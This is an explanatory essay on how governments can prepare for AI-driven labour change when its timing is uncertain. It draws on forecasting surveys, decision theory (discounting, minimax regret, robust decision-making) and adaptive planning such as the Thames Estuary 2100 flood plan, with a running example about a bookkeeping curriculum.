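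The public's two answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. Some people may expect that, but others may have answered the second question with a date that felt far off. The medians may also come from different people, so they don't prove any one person was inconsistent. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public's forecast for the end of the year was already too low in May.

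If an education ministry began a six-year reform in late 2026, the first class would start in late 2029 and graduate in 2032. If the superforecasters are right, AI could do a day's software work before that class started. If the public is right, AI would reach that point when the first graduates had been working for about five years. Bookkeeping is different from software, so neither forecast shows when bookkeepers' jobs will change.

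Experts and superforecasters expect AI to take much longer to exceed top professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute defined a system that could do this as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. A person who held both expert medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

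Expert and superforecaster predictions are not a reliable standard for judging the public's views, since both groups underestimated AI in 2022. Both have since revised their views faster than the public. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Experts raised theirs by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

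### The same risk over two years and ten

Asking the same people about two time horizons gives better evidence of how their worries change with distance. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks this way. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Economic conflict between countries fell from 1st to 19th.

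Respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 at each time horizon, and the World Economic Forum ranked the risks by average score. The ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, and a small change in a risk's average can drop it many places. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, 1,302 people gave usable responses, and 1,105 of them rated severity. They were decision-makers and specialists from business, government, universities and other organisations, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the public fears.

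AI also came 8th on the forum's list of risks for 2026, though it came 30th on the two-year list. The forum used a different question for the one-year list. Each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and 4% picked AI. A risk can rank high on this question if a few people worry about it a great deal, even when most people give it a low score.

The forum suggests that respondents either thought AI's harms were still distant or counted them under other headings. The second explanation is plausible because AI makes false information easier to produce, and respondents ranked "misinformation and disinformation" 2nd over two years. An official who saw only AI's rank of 30th might delay work on problems that respondents considered urgent but counted under another heading.

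### Two explanations from psychology

People may neglect distant events because they value later benefits less, which economists call discounting. Exponential discounting uses a fixed yearly rate r, so a benefit A that arrives in t years is worth A/(1 + r)^t today. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is worth A/(1 + kt), where a higher k means a more impatient person. The value then falls by a smaller percentage with each additional year of delay.

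As an invented example, suppose a minister can either buy new equipment for the old courses, which brings an immediate benefit worth 60 million, or build a new curriculum, which brings 100 million six years later. The table compares the two options ten years before the decision and on the day itself, with r at 14% and k at 0.2.

| Type of discounting | When she considers it | Equipment | Curriculum | Her choice |
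|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Ten years before | 16.2 | 12.3 | Equipment |
| Exponential | On the day | 60 | 45.6 | Equipment |
| Hyperbolic | Ten years before | 20.0 | 23.8 | Curriculum |
| Hyperbolic | On the day | 60 | 45.5 | Equipment |

The exponential discounter makes the same choice both times, because only the six-year gap between the benefits matters to her. The hyperbolic discounter sincerely plans to build the curriculum, then drops it when it is time to pay for it. She still values a benefit 30 years away at 14% of its full amount, compared with 2% for the exponential discounter. Hyperbolic discounting therefore explains repeated postponement better than it explains indifference to the far future.

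In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Richard Thaler found that people demand a lower annual rate of interest for longer delays. His typical respondent wanted $50 in a year, or $100 in ten years, in place of an imaginary $15 today, which implies annual interest of 233% over one year but about 21% over ten. Many later studies found the same decline, so the pattern is well supported, but its cause is less certain. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that students showed little bias towards the present when choosing between sums of money, and much more when choosing when to do tedious work. The second result is more relevant to preparation, which is usually work now for a benefit later, but students choosing over a few weeks are in a very different position from a ministry choosing over fifteen years.

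The British Treasury has long told officials to discount most benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, so a benefit in year 15 still counts for about 60% of its value. When a ministry shelves a good reform, the official discount rate is probably not the reason.

The other explanation is construal-level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s. They argued that people think about distant events abstractly, focusing on why they would do something, and about near events concretely, focusing on how. In an early experiment, students choosing an assignment due soon cared more about how easy it was, while those choosing one for a couple of months later cared more about how interesting it was. On this theory, "prepare workers for AI" sounds appealing in a ten-year strategy, and people picture the problems with instructors, rooms and exam boards clearly only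 when the work is about to start.

The evidence for construal level theory, the idea that people think more abstractly about distant events, is weaker than its fame suggests. Soderberg and colleagues (2015) pooled 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same kind of evidence, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated the effect. Tonn and Conrad found that people's picture of the future fades after about ten years. This fits the theory, but it could also be because people don't know what will happen that far ahead.

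### Elections and emergencies

The ministry's courses take six years to produce graduates, and most democracies hold general elections every four or five. The minister who pays for the courses may be out of office before anyone benefits. Voters may also discourage preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

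In survey experiments on American pension reform, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that much of people's reluctance to pay now for later benefits came from doubt that the benefits would arrive, so impatience may not be the main cause. If they are right, a minister could win support by making the benefits harder for a successor to cancel.

Urgent work also takes staff away from slower work. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2021 that the government's emergency planning team had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. That limited the team's work on other risks, and officials put off some pandemic planning shortly before Covid-19 reached Britain.

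### Offices meant to look further ahead

Some governments have set up offices to work on distant changes while ministers deal with urgent ones. Most of these offices can show that they produced reports, but far fewer can show that a report changed what a government did.

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the work, and the office produced about 750 studies before Congress closed it in 1995. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics complained that the studies took too long to help with bills.

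Of the four, this office has the best evidence of influence. In 1983 it reviewed research on lie detectors and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The review was part of the debate, but trade unions also lobbied for the ban, and nobody can say how Congress would have voted without the review. The office's defenders also credit its advice on a Social Security Administration computer purchase with saving hundreds of millions of dollars, while the office's annual budget was about $20 million. Both cases concerned decisions Congress already faced and did not require a forecast decades ahead.

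Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, which shows that a crisis can also start long-range work. The committee became permanent in 2000 and consists of 17 ordinary members of parliament. The government sends parliament a report on the future once every four-year term, and the committee writes the reply. The committee also commissions studies of new technologies, including a list of 100 radical ones that Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi first drew up in 2013.

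The clearest effect of the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future is that ministers have to put a long-term view in writing and defend it. The committee seldom handles bills, so few votes or amendments can be traced to it. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio studied it in *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon* (2020) and judged its influence mainly indirect. It may teach future ministers to think further ahead, but this effect is hard to separate from Finland's wider habit of planning.

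The British government's intelligence assessment staff launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for officials, in April 2020. Participants estimate the probabilities of world events and are scored on accuracy. The Economist reported in 2021 that about 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Like other tournaments, Cosmic Bazaar needs questions that can be scored fairly soon, so it does little to make officials look further ahead. Most of the questions are not public, and there is no public record of a minister making a different decision because of a forecast.

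The American Global Trends series had a much longer horizon. From 1997, the National Intelligence Council published a new edition about every four years, timed for the start of a presidential term, describing the world 15 to 20 years later. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, then under Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it was closing the group that wrote the series. The office claimed that a draft of the next edition violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda against the president's priorities. A forecasting office that reports to the current government can lose its independence or be closed if the government dislikes its forecasts.

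The 2008 edition of the series described a new and highly contagious respiratory disease spreading around the world by 2025, and the 2017 edition included a scenario with a pandemic in 2023. American agencies handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

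## How to prepare when the date is unknown

Officials who wait for a firm date before preparing may not get one until preparing has become slow and expensive. Planners in energy, defence and water supply worked on this problem long before anyone raised it about AI. In most of their methods, they start with a plan and ask under what conditions it would fail, because people can often answer that even if they can't say which year a change will come.

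### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, firms have built factories around the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, whose members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

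Collingridge advised governments to choose options they could reverse later, and to favour technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A large nuclear power station does badly by these criteria, because its owner spends most of the money over many years before it produces any electricity.

The education ministry can change its courses at any time, but it can't shorten their six-year lead time once the need is urgent. If it followed Collingridge's advice, it would divide each course into units of a few months, so that instructors could replace one unit without redesigning the rest. It would also lease machines that might soon be out of date. This flexibility usually costs more at the start, so a ministry that was sure of the future would do better with a cheaper fixed design.

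### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage, for example by vaccinating people against a known virus. Resilience is the ability to cope with a danger after it appears, and to recover. Training nurses to work on several wards builds resilience because it helps a hospital cope with an epidemic, a heatwave or a train crash.

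Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on anticipation. Many of the dangers people predict never arrive, and money spent on preventing them can't be spent on the ones that do. Blocking a new technology also allows harm it would have reduced to continue, such as deaths from a disease that a delayed drug would have treated. He preferred resilience, built on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and skilled people, which a society can use on almost any problem. He still favoured anticipation when people could predict a danger and knew an effective remedy. If they lacked one of these, he advised leaning towards resilience, and if they lacked both, relying on it.

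By that test, the ministry should start training new instructors now, because it knows roughly how many will retire in the next ten years and how to train their replacements. It doesn't know which tasks bookkeepers will keep, so a detailed course in checking AI-prepared accounts might be out of date before the first class graduated. Adult education places and income support during retraining would help displaced workers from any trade, but they are hard to defend in a budget because nobody can say in advance whom they will help.

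### Scenario planning

Scenario planning lets people prepare for several futures without deciding which is most likely. Herman Kahn, co-author of the 1967 list of innovations, popularised scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell turned them into a business tool in the early 1970s.

A planning team starts from a decision and lists the forces that could affect it. It then separates what past events have settled from what is still open. Wack compared the settled part to heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, which will predictably flood the cities downstream within days. The team picks the two or three open questions that matter most, combines the possible answers into a handful of futures, and writes a short history of each. Finally, it checks how its plans would do in each future.

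For bookkeeping, the ministry might ask whether AI will prepare accounts reliably by 2032, and whether the law will still require a qualified person to sign them. If AI is reliable and the law drops the signature rule, few graduates will find work as bookkeepers. If AI is reliable but the rule stays, firms will want fewer bookkeepers, who will need to know how to check accounts. If AI is unreliable, firms will want people with much the same training as today, with or without the rule. A course that taught both bookkeeping and checking would serve students in three of these four futures, and the ministry could plan retraining for the one in which few graduates find bookkeeping work.

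Before the 1973 crisis, Shell's planners had written scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices, and Wack credited them with helping managers respond faster than their rivals. But he had run the programme himself, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without it. A few scenarios also can't cover every possibility, and whoever picks them can leave out awkward possibilities.

### Robust decision-making

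A computer can test a plan against far more futures than a workshop can. RAND's interest in doing this goes back partly to an argument in 1982, when a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues with computer models of combat to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight, not predictions. Later RAND researchers kept using imperfect models, but to find the conditions in which a plan would fail.

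RAND designed robust decision-making for cases of deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely events are. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call it running the analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas they usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan for it.

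The method has four steps:

1. The people making the decision state their goals, the actions open to them and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions about the future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They look for changes that would protect the plan against those conditions, weigh what each change would cost, and test the revised plan again.

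RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and using about seven times as much recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

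The analysts varied six uncertain factors, and the plan failed only when three of them combined. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to hurt imported water supplies more than the agency expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan should do reasonably well. The discussion moved from whether to believe in climate change to these three measurable quantities, and according to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change came to support the revised plan.

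The largest improvement cost little at the start. RAND tested a version of the 2005 plan with the same first steps, in which the agency would check every five years whether demand was outgrowing supply and act if the gap passed a set limit. This cut failures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added early investment in recycling and in storing surplus water, which cut failures to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have prevented almost all failures, but that plan was also the hardest to carry out.

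These counts aren't probabilities, because the analysts chose futures to cover a wide range of assumptions. The model also assumes that the agency acts whenever the gap passes the limit, but a real agency might argue about it for years. And RAND was reporting on its own method.

Lempert and colleagues' second case shows how one assumption can decide a forecast. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a programme that backed private insurance against terrorism. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They could not predict what a future Congress would do after an attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing to uninsured owners. RAND varied the share of these owners' losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other factors. At almost any level of compensation above zero, renewing the programme saved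 taxpayers money. Congress did renew it, though legislators had other reasons.

Plans that can change have also done well in RAND's work on much longer periods. The book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) tested strategies for sustainable development over a century. One section is titled "No Fixed Strategy Is Robust", and the next covers strategies built around near-term milestones.

### Three plans and their costs

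The ministry can apply the same reasoning on a single sheet of paper. Suppose it can rebuild the courses fully now, wait until the change arrives, or work in stages. In the staged plan, it would start with something cheap, such as agreeing new standards and training a few instructors, and pay for the rest when an agreed signal appears. The table gives invented total costs in millions, including preparation and the harm to workers who aren't ready. Officials put the chance of an early change at 20%, and of a midway or late one at 40% each.

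| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if midway | Cost if late | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Wait | 40 | 16 | 5 | 16.4 | 30 |
| Cheap first stage, more on a signal | 18 | 8 | 6 | 9.2 | 8 |

The expected cost weights the cost of each outcome by its probability. For the staged plan it is 0.2 × 18 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.2, the lowest of the three plans.

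The staged plan's advantage over full preparation is small and depends on the probabilities. Suppose officials treat a midway and a late change as equally likely, and call the chance of an early one p. The staged plan then costs 18p + 7(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 10 for full preparation if p is below about 27%. Waiting is the cheapest plan only for someone at least 89% sure that the change will come late. So officials can disagree widely about the date and still choose the same plan, as long as they agree on whether the chance of an early change is above or below about 27%.

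Regret is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario. If the change comes late, waiting would have cost 5, so a ministry that spent 10 on full preparation has a regret of 5. If the change comes early, full preparation is the best plan, at a cost of 10, and the staged plan has a regret of 8 and waiting a regret of 30. A planner who follows the minimax regret rule chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is full preparation now.

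The rule doesn't need probabilities, so people who can't agree on any can still use it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to rank climate policies, because economists don't agree on which models of the climate and the economy are right. The rule favours faster emissions cuts. Another rule is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes this rule as often too conservative. In the ministry's table, both rules lead to full preparation.

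A weakness of minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which of the others looks best. Suppose the ministry adds a fourth option of never preparing and paying compensation instead, at a cost of 60 if the change is early, 30 if midway and 1 if late. Its largest regret is 50, so the ministry would reject it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the late scenario to 1, which raises the largest regret of full preparation from 5 to 9. The staged plan's largest regret stays at 8, so it now ranks best, although neither plan's costs have changed.

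### Ord's objection to planning by regret

Toby Ord thinks people who work on AI already give regret too much weight. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he returned to his example of the five-year book. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was still typesetting it, the author would feel foolish. Ord thinks fear of that feeling stops people from starting slow projects that would do more good on average, and he said that "no textbook on rationality" recommends choosing this way.

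He was talking about the feeling of having wasted years on one's own project. He would be wrong about the formal rule, minimax regret, which decision theorists have studied since Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951, but his complaint applies to it as well. Minimax regret gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. A ministry facing a hundred separate decisions like the one in the table would expect to pay 1,000 million if it always minimised regret and 920 million if it always minimised expected cost.

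The case for minimizing the largest regret is stronger when, as here, the decision comes only once. If the change comes early, ministers will have to answer to the people who lost their jobs. The ministry could treat the extra 0.8 million for full preparation as an insurance premium that cuts its largest regret from 8 million to 5 million, and then decide whether it is worth paying.

The fear of regret also doesn't always have the effect Ord describes. It deters his author from starting a slow project, but it leads the ministry to start one at once, because being late would be the ministry's worst mistake.

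Ord advises preparing for early dates as well as late ones. He compares governments with a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because a year is too short to build defences. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, because it may have ten years. Ord thinks politicians often make the mistake of choosing whichever expert's date is most convenient.

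### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for relying on resilience with AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products that developers build with them, and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. In their view, AI spreads only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, and most slowly where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases.

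If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have time to notice problems and correct them. They therefore favour measures such as reporting AI incidents, building technical expertise in government and strengthening ordinary defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because society would then depend on a few systems and fewer people would learn how to defend against them.

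Part of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" compares policies across scenarios, as the regret table does. The paper argues that drastic controls designed for superintelligent AI would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, while many resilience measures would help in either case. A critic could reply that resilience alone might do very badly if AI is not a normal technology. The choice then depends on how likely that is and how large the losses would be, and the two sides disagree about both.

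Evidence for the premise that AI will spread slowly is mixed. American firms seem to be taking up AI faster than factories took up electric motors, but the survey figures include minor uses such as writing adverts, and Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned with uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Evidence from programming fits their account better, since AI tools raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases.

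Slow diffusion also protects people less against misuse than against accidents. A hospital has to test a new tool, train staff and satisfy regulators, while fraudsters do none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. That works best where defenders are well organised, which many small firms aren't.

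### Adapting to AI that others already have

Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues make a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), based on the falling cost of copying AI capabilities. A company may restrict a dangerous capability, but building a system with the same capability costs less each year, so more and more groups will acquire it. Restrictions therefore only delay its spread, and society has to use that time to adapt. They define adaptation as reducing the harm done by a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion.

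People can adapt to a harmful use of technology by making it less likely, stopping it from causing damage, or limiting the damage afterwards. Suppose criminals use AI to imitate a manager's voice and tell a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice. Police can make the crime riskier by prosecuting it. The firm can require the bookkeeper to call back on a known number before paying. An insurer can cover the loss if the bookkeeper pays anyway. A ministry that runs a bookkeeping course could add the call-back rule next term without forecasting how good AI voices will be in 2035.

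The order in which a society does these things depends on how long each takes. If restrictions keep a capability rare for two years and banks need three to change their payment systems, customers will be exposed for a year. The banks should therefore begin before the capability spreads, even if nobody knows when that will happen.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) calls for AI companies to use robust decision-making in their safety policies. He argues that these policies concentrate on preventing accidents and do little to prepare for those that happen anyway. He blames incentives, because the benefits of preparing spread across society while the costs fall on the company that slows down or pays for spare capacity. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold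 was, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

He proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file the actions they would take and the resources they would commit. The authority running the registry could then spot gaps and clashes before an emergency. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

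Mengesha's registry would stress-test institutions, but it wouldn't replace the computer model at the centre of RAND's method. Water engineers can calculate roughly how much a dry decade will cost an agency, but nobody has a comparably good model for estimating how many frauds or lost jobs an AI capability will cause. The ministry could still do a narrower analysis. It could take a logistic adoption curve, vary its midpoint from five to thirty years and its rate of spread from electricity's to AI's, and count the futures in which each plan leaves graduates without work. The answers would be rough, but officials would learn which assumptions make their plan fail.

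### What to leave for later AI

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from almost the opposite premise to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), they argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. In 2025, MacAskill thought this would probably begin within three to seven years.

Human institutions wouldn't speed up to match faster technological change. If the last century had happened ten times faster, the Manhattan Project would have started about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted just over a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised the president during the actual thirteen-day crisis, said they would probably have acted far more aggressively with only 24 hours to decide.

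MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems can be left to future AI systems, which may solve them better than people can now. A technical puzzle can wait if it matters only after highly capable AI exists and such AI could solve it quickly. They recommend starting early on problems that will arrive before the AI that could help, and on work that takes a long time whoever does it. They also recommend acting while an opportunity is still open. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space before any of them knows who will be able to take the most. Efforts to stop a small group from using AI to seize power also have to come early, because later AI is unlikely to help anyone else remove the group.

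The distinction is useful even to people who don't expect an intelligence explosion. The ministry can leave detailed lesson plans until late, because AI may soon write good drafts in an afternoon. It should start negotiating standards with employers and unions early, because people need time to reach agreement and build trust, however good their software is. It should also start recruiting instructors early, because a workshop teacher needs years of practice in the trade.

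Deferring work to later AI has its own risks. The ministry might not be able to afford the best systems, or might not trust them with decisions about people's livelihoods. If progress is slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the deferred work may still be undone when the first students arrive.

### Sudden and irreversible harm

Resilience depends on surviving a mistake and learning from it. Robert Goodin, a political theorist who opposed Wildavsky in the debate over nuclear power, argued that trial and error works only when errors will be small and people will recognise them quickly. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that its makers could no longer control, might meet neither condition. Mengesha adds that earlier safety regimes, such as those for nuclear power, built trust over decades of practice. He thinks more severe harms and shorter response times could make learning by experience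 undesirable or impossible with AI.

Suppose an early change in the ministry's table would cost 100 million under the staged plan, because workers suffered a loss that no later spending could repair. Full preparation would then have a lower expected cost whenever the chance of an early change was above about 3%, compared with 27% before. People who fear irreversible harm from AI can therefore reasonably favour strong prevention even if they think the harm is unlikely.

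Defenders of resilience have two good replies. First, prevention fails too. If a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous attempts and fifty people try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Mengesha agrees that prevention should come first for threats to human survival, but he thinks extra money may do more good if spent on response, because response has received so little. Second, he argues that resilience begins before the damage. Spare hospital beds, agreed emergency procedures and trained staff help in a sudden crisis only if someone has prepared them beforehand.

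The other reply, Wildavsky's, is that officials may not know what to prepare for. The table assumes that they do, since full preparation costs 10 million whenever the change comes. This is partly true for an engineered virus, because laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences now. But no amount of money will buy a specific defence against harms that nobody has thought of. General resilience may be too weak for the worst of these, but it is the only protection available until someone works out what the danger is.

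The ministry's problem is milder. A student who trains for a job that disappears loses several years and some income but can train again, so the staged plan suits bookkeeping well. It would be a poor plan for controlling an engineered virus, because if the first stage were too small, there would be no time for a second.

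## Using near-term measurements to decide when to act

Under its staged plan, the ministry starts cheaply and pays for the rest when a trigger occurs. A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a planned action. Triggers make near-term tracking useful for long-term preparation, because officials can watch a few numbers without having to predict the year of a change. But a trigger works only if the warning time between it and the event is at least as long as the lead time of the action it starts.

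### How early a trigger has to be

Suppose a measured capability doubles every d months, and people are worried about a certain level of it. They set the trigger a factor k below that level, so the capability has to grow k-fold after the trigger before it reaches the level of concern. In t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). It therefore gets there when 2^(t/d) = k, which gives

warning time = d × log₂(k)

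If the capability doubles every 4 months and the trigger is 8 times below the level of concern, the remaining three doublings take 12 months. An action with a lead time of 24 months needs six doublings, so its trigger has to be 64 times below that level. If the capability doubles every 7 months, a trigger 8 times below the level gives 21 months of lead time. The table shows how large k has to be for different lead times.

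| Lead time | k if capability doubles every 4 months | k if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |
| 36 months | 512 | 35 |
| 72 months | 262,144 | about 1,250 |

The last row covers the ministry's six-year reform. Suppose officials worry about AI that can do a month of a bookkeeper's work (about 160 hours) without help, and the length of work AI can do doubles every four months. To get six years' warning, they would have to act when AI could do about two seconds of bookkeeping, and they could learn nothing from a test at that level.

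The cheap first stage helps with this. If the ministry has already agreed the standards, retrained the instructors and bought the equipment, only the three-year course is left, and the trigger rises to about 19 minutes of work. If it has also written a one-year conversion course for enrolled students, the trigger for that course can be 20 hours of bookkeeping, which a test could plausibly measure.

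The ministry could also track adoption, which usually moves more slowly than capability. On a logistic curve with a rate of spread r, the time for adoption to rise from a share a to a share b is

(1/r) × ln[ (b/(1 − b)) / (a/(1 − a)) ]

If adoption grows at a rate of roughly 0.5 a year, as AI adoption recently has among American firms, going from 5% to 50% takes about 5.9 years. At the rate of electric motors in factories, about 0.13, it takes almost 23. At the faster rate, if the ministry acted when 5% of firms used AI for bookkeeping, it would have nearly enough time for the whole reform before half of them did. Someone would have to measure that use separately, because a survey that also counted firms using AI to write adverts would set off the trigger too early.

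The warning-time formula assumes steady growth and sound measurement. If officials choose k = 8 when the capability doubles every 7 months, and growth then speeds up to a doubling every 4 months, their warning time falls from 21 months to 12. If a test understates what AI can do by half, they lose one doubling period of warning. Delays in testing and deciding also use up time. If the nominal warning is 12 months, testing every six months and then arguing over the result for three months could leave as little as three months to act.

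A lower trigger gives more time to act but causes more false alarms, since growth may stall before it reaches the level of concern. Under the cost-loss rule, actions that need few resources, such as drafting standards, can have very early triggers, while actions that need many should wait for stronger evidence.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

London's flood defences are a well-developed example of planning with triggers. After a catastrophic flood in 1953, Britain took about 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London that close when a storm pushes the sea upstream. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan called Thames Estuary 2100. It uses a method called adaptive pathways, in which planners map out several sequences of actions, then switch between sequences or change the dates of actions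 as measurements come in.

Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, start with an indicator, such as the sea level at Southend, and find the threshold at which the defences no longer give enough protection. They list possible responses and estimate how long each would take to plan and build. They then extend the measured trend to estimate when the indicator will reach the threshold, and subtract the lead time to find the decision point. Because the projection is uncertain, they count back from the earliest date in its range.

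In the worked example, the sea rises faster than the plan assumed. The decision to raise the defences downstream of the barrier moves from 2030 to 2015, the decision to improve the barrier from 2070 to 2050, and the decision to build a barrage across the estuary from 2120 to 2090. The dates of the west London projects, which depend on river flow, do not change.

Because sea level doesn't double every few months, planners can estimate the time left before it reaches a threshold by dividing the remaining rise by the yearly rate. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. A further 30 cm would take about 214 years at the slower rate and 83 at the faster one. Noisier indicators are less useful for deciding when to act. The agency has recorded increasing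 river flows, but they vary so much naturally that it can't yet tell whether the increase will last.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the barrier's future. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store flood water. It could add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier. Or it could build a new barrier at either of two sites further downstream, with one set of gates or with two sets and locks for ships. Four of the seven options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The versions with two sets of gates cost more, and current projections don't justify them, but the agency expects to need a barrier with two sets by 2120 whichever option it chooses now.

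To keep the options open, the agency needs rights to the land for all of them until it chooses one, in an estuary where land is in high demand. Its areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at one site and 7 at the other. Ramsbottom and Reeder also recommended building new defences on foundations strong enough for later raising, which costs more at the start but avoids demolition if the sea rises faster.

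The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The 2021 review covered ten indicators, including the condition of the walls, the number of people living behind them and the number of times the barrier closes. The agency keeps the planned heights of the defences fixed and changes only the dates. This gives engineers and landowners something stable to design for, even though nobody knows when they will need it. The first full update, in 2023, moved several deadlines:

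| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The deadline for replacing or upgrading the barrier stayed at 2070, but the deadline for choosing how to do it moved ten years earlier. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier choice leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction begins. The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. So the plan's original lead times were too short, which measurements of the sea could not have revealed.

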